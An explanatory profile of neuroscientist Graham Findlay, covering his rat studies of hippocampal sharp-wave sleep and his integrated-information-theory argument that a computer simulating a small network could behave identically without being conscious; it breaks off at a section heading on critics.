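# Graham Findlay: neuroscientist of sleep and consciousness at the University of Wisconsin–Madison

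## Who is Graham Findlay, and how did he come to study consciousness?

Graham Findlay is a neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who studies sleep and consciousness. He works in the laboratory of Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli, where he records electrical activity in rats' brains over days of sleeping and waking. He also does theoretical work on integrated information theory (IIT), Tononi's mathematical account of what consciousness is and which physical systems have it.

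Outside sleep research, Findlay is probably best known for the paper *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024). In it, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues asked whether a computer able to do everything a human does would also experience sights, sounds and thoughts. Using integrated information theory (IIT), they concluded that a digital computer could reproduce a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating the neurons in the person's brain, without reproducing the person's experience.

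Scientists are still arguing over the question two years later. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness by Shamil Chandaria and 13 co-authors, cites the paper. The same year, Tononi published *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* in *Nature* with the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Ned Block. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) cites that article. Some researchers, including the cognitive neuroscientist Steve Fleming, dislike this style of argument. In *Unconscious by default?* (2026), Fleming finds it equally dubious to say that AI is obviously not conscious and to say that it probably is, and he suspects that such statements are mostly shorthand for moral stances.

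IIT starts from experience, whereas many theories of consciousness start from the brain and look for the process that produces experience. *Integrated Information Theory* (Mayner, 2023), a doctoral thesis from the same laboratory, explains that IIT identifies the essential properties of experience and then works out what a physical system would have to be like to account for them. Tononi and his colleagues concluded that an experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects that a physical system has upon itself. The system's parts must affect one another so that the whole has causal power that it would lose if divided. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, for example, has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, yet people seem not to need it to be conscious. Mayner's explanation is that its circuits run largely in parallel and in one direction, so it probably lacks the integration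 that the cortex has.

Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, counts IIT as one of the field's two front runners. But Highfield is reporting on a paper by Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, two senior consciousness researchers, who think that no grand theory of consciousness has proved its worth.

IIT contradicts computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, traces this view to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1967 and summarizes it as the claim that consciousness is a computation. Functionalists expect that a mind, like a program, could run on many different machines. AI models are computations, so if the view is right, they could in principle be conscious. Talking like us would not be enough, since two systems can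 give the same answers through different computations. Kleiner argues, however, that if even one conscious organism is impossible to program, then the computation that produces consciousness must be tied to its particular hardware, and no ordinary program could perform it. For a functionalist, a good enough simulation of a brain has everything needed for consciousness. IIT disagrees because it holds that consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts act on one another, and simulating a brain does not change a computer's wiring.

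### From computer science to neuroscience

Findlay studied computer science before he turned to neuroscience. He earned a bachelor's degree in the subject from Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, according to *Graham Findlay, PhD*, his biography on the Center for Sleep and Consciousness website, which gives no year for the degree. He then worked at the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle on software for patch-clamp experiments with several electrodes at once and for whole-brain atlases, the reference maps researchers use to line up data from many different brains.

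Patch clamping measures the electrical activity of a single neuron from the inside. The experimenter presses a very fine glass tube against the cell until the membrane seals to the glass, then breaks through the patch of membrane under the tip. This connects the electrode in the tube with the cell's interior, so it can measure the cell's voltage and make it fire. With electrodes on several neighbouring cells, the experimenter can make one neuron fire and see which others respond, to learn which cells are connected by synapses and how strong those connections are.

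The Allen Institute's *How do our neurons connect?* (2022) describes how a team spent nine years using eight electrodes to catalogue more than 1,700 connections between neurons in mouse and human brains. According to the Allen Institute for Brain Science's *Synaptic Physiology Experiment Methods*, the team stimulated each cell in turn with trains of eight pulses, at 10 to 200 pulses a second, then waited for a variable time and sent four more. The responses showed how strong a connection was and how it changed with use. An institute doing this work would have reason to want programmers, though Findlay's biography does not link him to this project.

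It is uncertain when Findlay moved to Wisconsin, but he was publishing with Tononi's group by 2018. His earliest paper listed in a bibliographic database is from that year and describes PyPhi, the group's software for calculations in integrated information theory (IIT). His biography gives no reason for his interest in consciousness, but the order of events at least suggests that he brought needed programming skills to work on the theory.

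He did his doctorate in the university's Neuroscience Training Program, with Cirelli and Tononi as joint advisers. The program's page lists his interests as the neural basis of consciousness and the function of sleep. On 31 January 2024 he gave a talk in Virginia on his rat recordings. Virginia Tech's announcement, *Hippocampal Sharp Wave Sleep*, described him as a doctoral candidate, though its summary of the talk called him "Dr. Findlay". By July 2026 the site of the laboratory where he had trained listed him as a PhD and a postdoctoral research associate, so he most likely received the degree between those two dates.

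### The laboratory in Madison

Tononi and Cirelli, who are married, have worked together since 1984, when Tononi was a psychiatry resident at the University of Pisa and Cirelli was a medical student in his sleep laboratory. Tononi earned a doctorate in neuroscience for work on how the brain regulates sleep. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Giulio Tononi, MD, PhD*, he then worked at The Neurosciences Institute from 1990 to 2000, first in New York and later in San Diego. The couple moved to Madison in 2001. Their joint laboratory had more than 20 researchers in 2017, according to *Sleep Researchers Walking Conversations Help Foster Research Breakthroughs*, a profile in the university's medical alumni magazine.

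Their best-known idea about sleep is the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis. It holds that learning while awake strengthens synapses on balance, which cannot continue indefinitely, and that sleep weakens them again, leaving room to learn more the next day. Cirelli's side of the laboratory tests the idea in rats, mice and fruit flies, partly by measuring synapses under an electron microscope. She told the magazine that a few hours of sleep shrink them by 18 percent on average. In a mouse study described in *Making waves* (de Chassey, 2026), the researchers produced sleep-like activity in the cortex of awake animals, which then needed less sleep and remembered better. Cirelli took this as direct evidence that sleep's restorative effect comes from neurons switching on and off together, a pattern typical of deep sleep.

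Sleep gives consciousness researchers something hard to find elsewhere, a healthy brain that loses consciousness every night and later recovers it. Its neurons stay active throughout, so neural activity alone can't be enough for consciousness. Dreams also help, because a sleeper may be having an experience at one moment and none at another. In one study that Mayner describes, researchers sent magnetic pulses into the brains of people in non-REM sleep, the kind that includes deep sleep, then woke them and asked whether they had been dreaming. When the sleepers reported no dream, the brain's orderly response to the pulse had been shorter, and the electrical recording had shown a larger dip, a sign that neurons were falling silent.

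Tononi and his colleagues read such results as support for IIT, because a cortex whose neurons keep falling silent cannot sustain the long chains of cause and effect that the theory requires. They have also developed a practical test based on this idea, in which they stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse, record the response with electrodes on the scalp, and calculate how far a computer could compress the recording. A complex response that spreads through the cortex is harder to compress, so it scores higher than a simple or local one. Mayner reports that the score tracks consciousness well in people who are awake, dreaming, in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia, and in patients with brain injuries. The score is only a proxy for integrated information, and someone who rejects IIT could use the same test without contradiction.

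The laboratory's interest in machines is also older than Findlay's 2024 paper. According to the 2017 profile, Tononi was about to travel to Cambridge, at Google's invitation, to discuss whether machines can be conscious, and his theory implies that they cannot. Mayner's thesis cites a 2019 work by Findlay and others on the ethics of artificial intelligence. In the 2024 paper, Findlay and his co-authors set out to demonstrate Tononi's conclusion on computers small enough to analyse in full.

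### The people he works with

Findlay has published nearly all his views jointly. Tononi, the last-named author of the 2024 paper, proposed IIT in 2004 and has led its development ever since. Cirelli is co-head of the laboratory and joint adviser of Findlay's doctorate. She researches what sleep does to the brain and is not an author of the 2024 paper.

William Marshall, the paper's second author, is a mathematician at Brock University in Ontario. He had earlier led a proof that a system with a lot of integrated information must also be able to enter a wide variety of states, but that the reverse isn't necessarily true. This matters to experimenters because they can observe the variety of states far more easily than they can calculate integration. Marshall now works on how to test machines for consciousness. He told Education News Canada (*Brock-led team explores framework for researching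 machine consciousness*, 2026) that asking them is no use, since he could easily program a computer to say that it is conscious and feels pain. He and Wisconsin colleagues won a prize in 2025 for an essay on this problem.

Larissa Albantakis, a scientist at Wisconsin, has worked with Tononi on integrated information theory (IIT) for years. The Cirelli-Tononi Lab lists her as first author and Findlay as third author of the paper that sets out the theory's current version, IIT 4.0. William Mayner earned his doctorate in the lab in 2023. In his thesis, he presents PyPhi, which he describes as the main tool for theoretical work on IIT. He also thanks Albantakis and Marshall as mentors and Findlay as a colleague.

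Christof Koch, a neuroscientist, is the best-known of the group after Tononi. He has argued for IIT in a book and in papers with Tononi, and Mayner names him as a collaborator at the Allen Institute. Findlay's biography mentions the institute but not Koch, so the shared affiliation is not evidence that the two worked together there. The 2024 paper has seven authors, and the remaining one is Isaac David.

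### Findlay's own part, and the ecephys software

Findlay divides his work into theoretical and empirical halves. He says the theoretical half concerns "the relationship between function and phenomenology according to Integrated Information Theory", or how what a system does relates to what it is like to be that system. In the empirical half, he records from many places in a rodent's brain at once using Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles with hundreds of recording sites along their length. With these recordings, he aims to understand the neural basis of consciousness and find out what sleep is for. The study he presented in Virginia is mostly about the purpose of sleep. He and his colleagues recorded from the cortex and the hippocampus, a region central to memory, for 48 hours at a time.

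The patch-clamp electrodes he worked with at the Allen Institute each connect with the inside of one cell. A Neuropixels probe sits in the fluid between cells and picks up signals from many neurons together, so researchers then have to work out which neuron produced each electrical spike. Processing two days of such data from a freely moving rat takes a lot of software, and the laboratory wrote some of its own. The Wisconsin Institute for Sleep and Consciousness's *ecephys* is a collection of Python tools for this kind of recording. The name is short for extracellular electrophysiology, the measurement of electrical signals from outside cells.

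The software's description does not name its programmers, but Findlay has clearly contributed to it. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded three reports of problems or planned changes to ecephys, all from his account, which was listed as a collaborator on the project. The group's setup instructions for its recording software, also reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, begin with copying a repository from his personal account. These records do not show how much of the code he wrote. Ecephys is an in-house tool, for which Ecosyste.ms counted 84 rounds of changes in a single year and three users who had starred it.

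Findlay published *Code for "Hippocampal sharp wave sleep"* alongside his study of the rat hippocampus. The code takes most of its core functions from ecephys, and other researchers can use it to redo the analysis from the raw recordings to the finished figures.

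## What has his sleep research found?

Findlay has studied what the hippocampus does while an animal sleeps and how to tell when it needs sleep. Both problems bear on the question of why animals sleep at all. A sleeping animal can't feed or watch for predators, and one that misses sleep tends to make up for it later. According to the summary of his 2024 talk at Virginia Tech, sleep probably serves some essential function because it has these drawbacks and is tightly regulated.

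### Sleep need and slow waves

Sleep need, the pressure to sleep, builds up during waking and falls during sleep. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they look for brain activity that rises and falls with it. The best-understood sign is the cortical slow wave. In deep sleep, large groups of neurons in the cortex fire together and then fall silent together, up to four times a second, and electrodes pick up this rhythm as a large, slow wave. After a long time awake, slow waves are big and plentiful in the first hours of sleep, then shrink as sleep goes on.

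According to the laboratory's synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, slow waves are large after a day awake because learning has strengthened synapses, and strongly connected neurons switch on and off together. As sleep weakens the synapses, the neurons fall out of step and the waves get smaller. The hypothesis also holds that slow waves help relieve the need for sleep that they indicate, because the alternation of firing and silence helps weaken the synapses.

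That last claim is hard to prove by watching animals sleep, since slow waves and synaptic strength could decline together without one causing the other. Kort Driessen and colleagues tested it in the laboratory's 2026 mouse study, *Induction of cortical ON/OFF periods in awake mice fulfills sleep functions*. For 30 minutes, they used pulses of light to force neurons in one hemisphere of awake, sleep-deprived mice into the on–off pattern, leaving the other hemisphere alone for comparison. When the mice fell asleep, de Chassey reports, the treated side had less slow-wave activity, and two molecular markers of synaptic strength had dropped there as much as they would in natural sleep. This is good evidence that the pattern itself performs some of sleep's functions. But the researchers treated only areas of cortex that handle movement and touch, and Adrien Peyrache, a neuroscientist at McGill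 University who was not involved in the study, thinks it is still unclear whether treating one region can restore the whole brain.

### What replay is for

The hippocampus interests sleep researchers largely because of replay. In *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018) explain that some of its neurons, called place cells, fire when an animal is in a particular spot. As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire one after another. When the rat later rests, the same cells often fire again in the same order, but within a fraction of a second. Researchers first described replay in the 1990s, and many have since seen it as rehearsal. In their view, the hippocampus repeatedly runs through the day's memories at high speed during sleep and gradually passes them to the cortex.

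In *The evolving view of replay and its functions in wake and sleep* (*SLEEP Advances*, 2020), Findlay, Tononi and Cirelli reviewed the evidence and concluded that replay is much more complicated than the rehearsal of past events during sleep. It also happens in waking animals, can run backwards, and sometimes traces a route that the animal never took. They thought that replay might help animals to learn what places are worth, make decisions and plan, as well as store memories. They cautioned that researchers still knew little about its role in cognition, or about how much it differs between sleep and waking.

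To tie these observations together, they looked to reinforcement learning, the theory of how an animal or a program learns from reward. One of its classic problems is credit assignment, which means working out which earlier choices led to a reward. Suppose a rat runs through positions A, B and C in a maze and finds food just after C. It gives C a value of 1 because C leads straight to food, and it values each earlier position at 90 percent of the next one's value. If it updates these values only as it runs forward, it learns only C's value on the first run, because it had not yet found anything of value beyond A and B when it left them. It needs two more runs before any value reaches A. If its hippocampus replays the first run backwards from the food, however, C gets 1, B gets 0.9 and A gets 0.81 at once.

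This account also makes sense of why animals replay routes they never took, since joining pieces of different journeys could reveal a shortcut without the animal having to walk it. Findlay and his co-authors were encouraged that these theories had begun to yield testable predictions.

Other theories can account for some of the same findings. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* describes replay as closer to ordinary remembering, in which recalling one experience brings back its context, and the context prompts the next memory. This theory addresses much the same findings, including backward replay while an animal consumes a reward and, in some experiments, a bias away from the paths it took most recently. Backward replay alone therefore can't show whether the brain is doing reinforcement learning.

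It is also hard to establish that a replay has occurred. The 2020 review warned that researchers still disagreed about how to measure replay, and that these disputes, along with theoretical biases, might force them to reassess part of the literature. A replay is brief, and researchers record only a small sample of the cells involved, some of which will fire in a plausible order by chance. They therefore have to decide how orderly a sequence must be to count as a replay. Researchers who expect copies of recent runs may also design an analysis that detects only those.

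Five years later, *Awake replay* (2025) found only marginal evidence that waking rodents use replay to make decisions on the spot. It considered it more likely that waking replay lets an animal learn from imagined experience for later use, and that it tags memories for storage during the sleep that follows. György Buzsáki's team at New York University has evidence for tagging, described in The Scientist's *How the Brain Selects What Experiences to Keep*. When animals stopped for a reward in a maze, the bursts of hippocampal activity most resembled the firing from their last five runs, and bursts during later sleep resembled those waking ones. The 2025 review keeps the 2020 review's emphasis on learning but is more doubtful about decisions, and the role it gives sleep is close to the traditional one.

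### Hippocampal sharp wave sleep

Those bursts are sharp waves and their ripples. They begin when neurons in one part of the hippocampus, CA3, fire together and excite the next part, CA1. The input produces a large voltage swing, the sharp wave, among the branches of the CA1 cells, while a ripple of 150 to 250 cycles a second appears near the cell bodies. Researchers have mostly studied the role of sharp waves in memory. In the rat study, Findlay and his colleagues asked whether sharp waves might also show how much sleep the hippocampus needs, as slow waves do for the cortex.

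A rat's hippocampus lies beneath its cortex, so a single Neuropixels probe can record from both. The researchers made 48-hour recordings from freely moving rats and looked at how sleep loss changed the activity. They concluded that sharp waves reliably indicate the hippocampus's need for sleep. They also found evidence that the hippocampus can sleep "somewhat independently" of the cortex, while the cortex is awake. They named the hippocampus's sleep state hippocampal sharp wave sleep, by analogy with slow wave sleep.

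To support the first claim, sharp waves would have to behave like slow waves. They should be largest or most frequent when a rat first falls asleep and decline as it sleeps. They should start at a higher level after the rat has been kept awake, and the increase should be larger the more sleep it has lost. Long recordings help because researchers can compare the same rat at the same time of day, with and without sleep loss. Awake rats also produce sharp waves when they sit still, and tired rats probably sit still more, so stillness alone could explain an increase. To rule this out, researchers would have to find the increase in equal stretches of stillness.

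The claim about independence needs more evidence. With electrodes in both regions, the researchers could look for periods when the cortex had the fast, irregular activity of waking while the hippocampus had sharp waves. But sharp waves are known to occur in quiet waking, so finding them might only mean that the rat was resting. To call the state sleep, the researchers would need to show that these waking sharp waves relieve the need, so that a rat that has had many of them has fewer later, and that the hippocampus responds less to what is happening outside it. Findlay's abstract describes the state as "disconnected" and homeostatically regulated, so the team presumably tested for both, though the abstract gives no measurements.

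The same laboratory had found a precedent in the cortex. In *Local sleep in awake rats*, Vyazovskiy, Olcese and colleagues (2011) found that groups of cortical neurons in awake rats briefly stopped firing, as they do in deep sleep. According to The Scientist's *Napping Neurons*, this happened more often the longer the rats stayed awake, and rats reaching for a sugar pellet tended to do worse when neurons in the motor cortex had gone quiet. That link to behaviour strengthened the case for calling it sleep. A comparable result for the hippocampus might be that an awake rat briefly has trouble remembering where it is.

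But the hippocampus and the cortex also work together. Swanson and Chinigo (2025) start from the view that storing memories during sleep relies on coordination between hippocampal ripples and the cortex's on–off cycles. The "somewhat" in Findlay's claim is therefore important, as is the degree of independence he found.

The public record doesn't settle that. It consists of the January 2024 seminar abstract and Findlay's 2025 code repository, apparently with no journal article, preprint or thesis. The abstract omits the number of rats and the size of the effects. The code suggests that a manuscript was well under way, but the repository links to neither a paper nor the recordings. Until the team releases those, outsiders can inspect the method but can't check the results, so both claims are best treated as preliminary.

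### The sleep-deprived rats in Michigan

Giri, Kaya and colleagues at the University of Michigan have published a similar experiment in full, in *Sleep loss diminishes hippocampal reactivation and replay* (2023). They recorded from the hippocampus of seven rats in 16 sessions of about 12 hours each. Each rat spent about an hour running for water in a maze it had never seen, then went back to its cage. In some sessions the rat could then sleep freely, and in others the experimenters first kept it awake for five hours by gentle handling.

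The sleeping rats produced about 34 sharp-wave ripples a minute in the first two and a half hours and 28 in the next. In the rats kept awake, the rate rose from 30 to 34. That increase was too small to rule out chance, but the rate in the second period was clearly higher than in the sleeping rats. So far, this fits Findlay's first claim well enough, since the rate fell only in the rats that slept.

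The results from recovery sleep fit less well with the idea that ripples are a hippocampal equivalent of slow waves. Slow waves surge when a sleep-deprived animal falls asleep, so ripples should too. In the Michigan rats, ripples instead fell to about 27 a minute, well below the 34 at the start of undisturbed sleep.

Perhaps the size of sharp waves is a better measure than their number, and Findlay's abstract doesn't specify which he used. Giri and colleagues found that sharp waves were smaller during sleep deprivation, about 4.1 millivolts compared with 5.1 in sleeping rats. They grew again in recovery sleep, but only to about their size in ordinary sleep. A possible explanation more favourable to Findlay is that waking sharp waves are a kind of hippocampal sleep, so the deprived rats had been getting some all along and needed less afterwards. This would reconcile the two studies, but nobody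 seems to have tested it on the Michigan data.

Giri, Kinsky and their colleagues published the final version in *Nature* in 2024 under the same title, with a slightly different comparison. The preprint's statistics had treated tens of thousands of ripples as independent, though many came from the same animal. With a method that allowed for this, the difference in sharp-wave size between sleeping and deprived rats was only a trend. The result for ripple strength was more robust, with strength rising over the hours of deprivation and falling over the hours of sleep. The researchers suggested that ripple strength and frequency could serve as indicators of sleep pressure, with the advantage over slow waves of being measurable in waking animals. They also saw isolated slow waves in the hippocampus become more common as deprivation went on, a possible sign of brief or local sleep. Both points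 are close to what Findlay had said in Virginia. The Michigan group has also released its code and much of its processed data in *sleep loss hippocampal replay* (Giri and Kinsky, 2024).

Findlay's proposal groups sharp waves in sleep and waking into one state, but the Michigan group emphasizes a difference in memory. Its sleep-deprived rats had abundant sharp waves, but these reactivated much less of the activity from their maze run. In four of seven deprived sessions, the rats showed virtually no reactivation of the firing patterns from the run, and in the other three it faded faster than in sleep. Recovery sleep brought back some reactivation, but only about a third as many full replays as in the equivalent stretch of natural sleep. So if a tired rat's hippocampus does sleep while the rat is awake, that sleep seems to be a poor substitute for natural sleep when it comes to the day's memories.

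The Michigan results also bear on the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis. Hippocampal neurons fired less as the rats slept and stayed more active in those kept awake, much as the hypothesis would predict. But replay faded faster in the rats kept awake, whereas one might expect it to persist if waking mainly strengthens synapses, because the pathways formed in the maze would stay strong. Giri and his colleagues suggested that waking may strengthen connections indiscriminately, so that whatever happens in the cage afterwards interferes with the memory of the maze.

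## Why does he argue that a computer could act like us without being conscious?

Findlay's theoretical work deals with networks far simpler than a rat's brain, some with only three or four parts. He and his co-authors designed a computer that perfectly simulates a four-part network, then analysed both using integrated information theory (IIT). The two had very different cause–effect structures, which in IIT means that they could not have the same experience. From this result, the researchers argue that a computer could act like a person without being conscious.

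Findlay also helped develop the tools for this kind of analysis. He was the fourth of six authors on the 2018 paper about the PyPhi software. In *System Integrated Information* (2023), Marshall, Grasso, Findlay and seven colleagues worked out how to measure whether a system is one thing or a collection of several. Later that year, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, by Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, set out the whole procedure. Findlay is one of eight co-first authors among that paper's 16 authors.

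### How the theory measures a network

The calculation starts with a transition probability matrix, a table that gives the probability of a network going from each possible state to each possible next state. Researchers fill it in by setting the network to each state in turn and seeing what follows, because a network left to run might never visit some of its states. Four on–off units have 16 possible states, so their table has 16 rows and 16 columns. If chance plays no part, each state leads to just one next state, and a list of 16 next states describes the network completely.

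The second step is to calculate system integrated information, or φs, which measures how much of a network's power over itself is lost when the network is divided. Suppose that units A and B each copy the other's last state, and that A is on and B is off. Next, A is certain to be off and B on. If both connections are cut and a coin toss decides each unit's input, that outcome has only a one in four chance. The loss is p × log₂(p/q), where p is the outcome's probability in the intact network and q is its probability after the cut. Here that is 1 × log₂(1/0.25), or 2. Albantakis and colleagues call the unit of measurement an ibit, for intrinsic bit.

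They make a similar calculation for causes, measuring how strongly the current state points to a particular earlier one, and keep the smaller of the two results. The theory requires the cut that loses the least in proportion to the most it could lose. In the example, cutting one connection loses 1 ibit out of a possible 1, and cutting both loses 2 out of a possible 2. The proportions are tied, and the rules select the larger loss in a tie, so φs is 2.

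If A influenced B but B had no influence on A, cutting the route from B to A would lose nothing, and φs would be zero. φs is also zero for any network with a part that only sends signals to the rest or only receives them, however large the network is and whatever it can do.

Many overlapping sets of units may have some φs, but according to IIT, an experience has definite borders. A person sees a whole visual field, without a second experience of just its left half at the same time. IIT therefore counts only the set with the highest φs, which it calls a complex, and rules out every set that overlaps with it. In one three-unit network, two of the units together had a φs of 0.17. One of those two had 0.04 by itself, and all three units had 0.13, so the pair was the complex. The researchers then set the complex aside and look for the next one among the remaining units.

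The last step is to work out the complex's cause–effect structure. The researchers check whether each subset of its units has a cause and an effect within the complex that its members do not have separately. If it does, they call it a distinction. Distinctions are related when their causes or effects involve the same units in the same states. Each distinction and relation gets a value, and Φ is the sum of these values. IIT treats Φ as the quantity of consciousness.

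A network can have a high φs and still have little Φ. In one of the paper's examples, six units form a ring, each copying the one before it. The ring holds together well, with a φs of 1.74, but its Φ is only 7.65 because no group of units does anything jointly. Another six-unit network, a lattice with denser and more varied connections, has 27 of a possible 63 distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations among them, and a Φ of 11,452. Taken literally, these figures mean the lattice has about 1,500 times as much consciousness as the ring.

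Φ depends on what units could do as well as what they are doing. One five-unit network had a Φ of 22.26 with a certain unit switched on, and somewhat less with that unit off. When the researchers fixed the unit off, so that it could no longer switch on, Φ dropped to 3.35, even though every unit was in the same state as before. So according to IIT, two systems can be in the same state at a given moment and differ in their experience.

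Circuits that behave identically can differ in Φ. Albantakis and colleagues designed three circuits that could run a tollbooth, each counting coins and opening the gate at the eighth. Each circuit has three internal units, and all three circuits cycle through eight internal states in step. But their units are connected differently, and Φ is 21.01 in the first circuit and 3.64 in the second. In the third, one unit sends signals to the other two and gets none back, so φs is zero and the circuit splits into three tiny complexes.

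### A computer that simulates four units

Coin counters are very different from computers that run programs, which are what functionalists mostly have in mind. An earlier version of the theory had a similar limitation. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, compared a network with extensive feedback to a one-way network that gave the same outputs for at least four time steps. The one-way network necessarily had no integrated information. A real computer is a harder case because it has memory and feedback.

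Findlay and colleagues addressed that case in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, which they posted online in December 2024 and revised in March 2025. It grew out of a paper for a 2019 symposium on conscious AI. No journal seems to have published it, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* still cited it as a preprint in September 2026.

The network to be simulated, called the target, has four on–off units named P, Q, R and S. It is deterministic, so each of its 16 possible states has only one next state, and 64 bits (16 next states of four bits each) describe everything it can do. The computer that simulates it has 117 units, each a simple logic element, and is a miniature version of the standard design in which a machine keeps its program in memory. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025), by Marshall, Findlay and colleagues,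 explains how the computer works.

Suppose P and R are on and Q and S are off, written as 1010, and the target always goes from 1010 to 0111. The computer's data register, made up of four units called P′, Q′, R′ and S′, now holds 1010. The program and instruction registers hold the target's table. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects one of many inputs, uses the current state to find the right entry in the table, 0111. A set of buffer units holds this new state while P′ to S′ stay at 1010, since changing them too early would disrupt the calculation. After eight updates, the clock lets the new state through, P′ to S′ change to 0111, and the next step begins.

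Anyone who checked those four units once every eight updates would see the same sequence of states as in the target, for as long as both ran. The researchers call this functional equivalence, a stricter standard than giving the same answers to the same questions.

All four units of the target belong to a single complex, with many distinctions and relations and a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a φs of zero. It breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6, and the result was much the same whatever state the computer was in. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues later added this result to their 2022 essay on free will, *Only what exists can cause*, which calls the computer as a whole an aggregate of "dust". According to the essay, the small complexes are parts such as memory registers and the clock, and their structures are unrelated to the target's.

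Under IIT, every complex has some Φ and therefore some trace of experience, and this computer contains 24 complexes. But there is no single subject to which the simulated states of P, Q, R and S could belong.

The clock probably explains part of the result. A computer's clock normally sets the pace for the other parts and takes no input from them. If this one does too, any set that includes both the clock and the parts it drives has a φs of zero, for the same reason as the third coin counter. Marshall and colleagues emphasize bottlenecks more, meaning the narrow channels through which most of a computer's signals have to pass. Albantakis and colleagues had shown the effect of a bottleneck in a network of six units, where one unit relayed signals between the other five. Many combinations of the other units' states could have produced the relay's current state, so it carried little information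 about any one of them. The network split into a pair and four single units.

Bottlenecks also made the analysis possible. The computer has about 1.7 × 10³⁵ possible states, so nobody could write out its full table. Marshall and colleagues explain that the bottlenecks let them take shortcuts that they could not take with a densely connected network of the same size.

The researchers then changed the target to see whether the result depended on what the computer was simulating. The new target, WXYZ, follows Rule 110, in which a unit's next state depends on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. The unit will be off if all three are on, if all three are off, or if only the left-hand neighbour is on, and it will be on otherwise. The rule is simple, but a long enough row of such units can carry out any computation.

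WXYZ's cause–effect structure differed substantially from that of PQRS. The computer could simulate either target by running a different program on the same circuits, but its own structures stayed small and simple. The researchers could therefore show that two systems with the same function can have different structures, and that one machine can keep roughly the same structures when its function changes.

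### Could the computer count as four larger units?

A functionalist might answer that the researchers looked at the computer too closely. A brain might not seem very conscious either if someone analysed it atom by atom. We could instead divide the computer into four large units, each consisting of the circuitry behind P′, Q′, R′ or S′, and treat eight small updates as one. This four-unit system has exactly the same table as the target. IIT calculates everything from the table, so it seems the computer should have the target's φs and Φ too.

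IIT does allow large units. In a brain they might be neurons or groups of neurons, and the right size is whichever gives the complex the highest φs. But a group of parts can count as one unit only if it is well integrated itself. Treated as a system, the group must have a higher φs than any smaller system inside it. Albantakis and colleagues argue that without this condition, one could "make something out of nothing" by building an integrated whole from pieces that are not integrated. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic units*, have since published the full method for finding a system's units.

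The division into four fails this test. P′ gets its next value through the table, the multiplexer and the clock, and Q′, R′ and S′ depend on the same machinery, so it does not separate neatly into four integrated groups. In their 2025 essay, Marshall and colleagues report that the groups that do qualify as units do not correspond to what the computer is simulating. Even with these larger units, the bottlenecks prevent a complex with high Φ.

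Much of the argument depends on this condition. If any group of parts could be a unit, the computer would have the same cause–effect structure as its target, and functional equivalence would imply phenomenal equivalence. The condition has a rationale unrelated to computers, that the parts of a conscious system should meet the same standard as the whole. But a functionalist who already doubts IIT has little reason to accept the condition.

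### From 117 units to a human brain

The team's calculations cover two four-unit targets and one small computer. The team extrapolates from these to people, and is suitably careful in the abstract of the 2024 paper, where it writes "possibly" before the part about simulating the brain's neurons.

Marshall and colleagues extend their argument from the small computer to a brain simulator. They argue that engineers could in principle make the computer any size, and that the features that break it up would remain. This is reasonable, since a bigger machine of the same design would still have a clock and bottlenecks. But the argument is based on the design, and nobody could check it by direct calculation because, as Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge, a full analysis is feasible only for idealized systems of a few units.

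A brain simulator would also have to work differently from the small computer, because every unit added to a target doubles the length of its table. A complete table for just 300 on–off units would have more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. A practical simulator would instead calculate each neuron's next state from a rule. This difference matters less than one might expect, because under IIT consciousness depends on the hardware, not the program. The small computer also differs most from modern AI systems in its hardware. Like a textbook computer, it works through one instruction at a time, whereas the chips that run today's AI models do thousands of calculations in parallel. Those chips may well have the same faults by IIT's standards, but the 2024 result does not establish that.

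Tononi had concluded that a simulated brain would not be conscious well before there was a worked example. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, compared consciousness to mass. A computer simulation of a giant star does not bend space–time around the machine, and they argued that a simulated brain would likewise lack the real causal powers that make the original conscious. This comparison assumes the point in dispute, because functionalists think consciousness is more like addition, which a simulated calculator really does perform.

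If IIT is true, neither conversation nor any other behaviour can show that a conventional computer is conscious, and better AI software will not make it conscious. The computer could still be at least as intelligent as a person. The theory also implies that an animal species that behaves very differently from us could be highly conscious if its brain is organized in the right way. Marshall and colleagues still think evolution gives reason to expect intelligence and experience to go together in people.

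The group is still revising the theory, and the figures for the four-unit target may change. A 2026 paper, *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, updates φs to require that a system provide itself with a range of alternative states. Marshall and colleagues argue that this requires some real randomness, which the 2024 target lacks. They want to add randomness to both the target and the computer in future comparisons. If the target scored much lower under the new measure, the contrast with the computer would be less striking, but the computer would be no more integrated than before.

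This argument does not rule out conscious machines in general, because IIT does not require a conscious system to be alive or made of cells. Marshall and colleagues limit their conclusion to conventional computers and leave open whether quantum computers or neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons, could support a large complex. Under IIT, a chip that did would be conscious whether or not it behaved like a person.

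## What do critics say, and how has his group replied?

Critics argue that if behaviour can't show whether a machine is conscious, it is hard to see how anyone could show that integrated information theory (IIT) is wrong about one. They had been making this argument for five years before Findlay and his colleagues published their 2024 paper.

### The unfolding argument

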